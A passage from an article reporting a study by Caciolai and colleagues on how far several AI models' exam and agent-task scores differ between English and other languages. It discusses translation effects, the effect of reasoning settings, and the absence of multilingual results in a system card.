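This doesn't mean that the closed models are better at other languages than at English. GPT-5.5 translated the questions into English, so any translation errors count against the English score. Some questions, such as one about Polish spelling, also make little sense in English, and language and linguistics is the largest subject in the exams, with 28,000 questions. The models may also recall local facts more easily in the language in which they learned them.

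On region-independent questions, the advantage of the original language falls from 8.5 points to 5.6 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 4.3 to 1.0 for Claude Opus 4.7. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scores 1.1 points higher in English on these questions.

On the agent tasks, where the translation went the other way, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all did clearly worse outside English. Translation faults therefore push the two results in opposite directions. They can't explain the whole difference, because the researchers attributed more than half of Claude's gap to its own mistakes. Agent tasks also take many steps, so a small misunderstanding is more likely to spoil the result.

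More reasoning doesn't remove the gap on agent tasks either. Caciolai and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 at two high reasoning settings in English, Italian, Japanese and Turkish. The higher setting reduced the average gap from 9.2 points to 7.8. At that setting, the gap disappeared on tasks that required adapting to changes but was still 12.4 points on those that required carrying out instructions.

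The companies have since released stronger models, so these figures may not describe the current gap. Developers don't always publish a comparison themselves. Caciolai and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which describes the model's tests and risks, contains no multilingual results.
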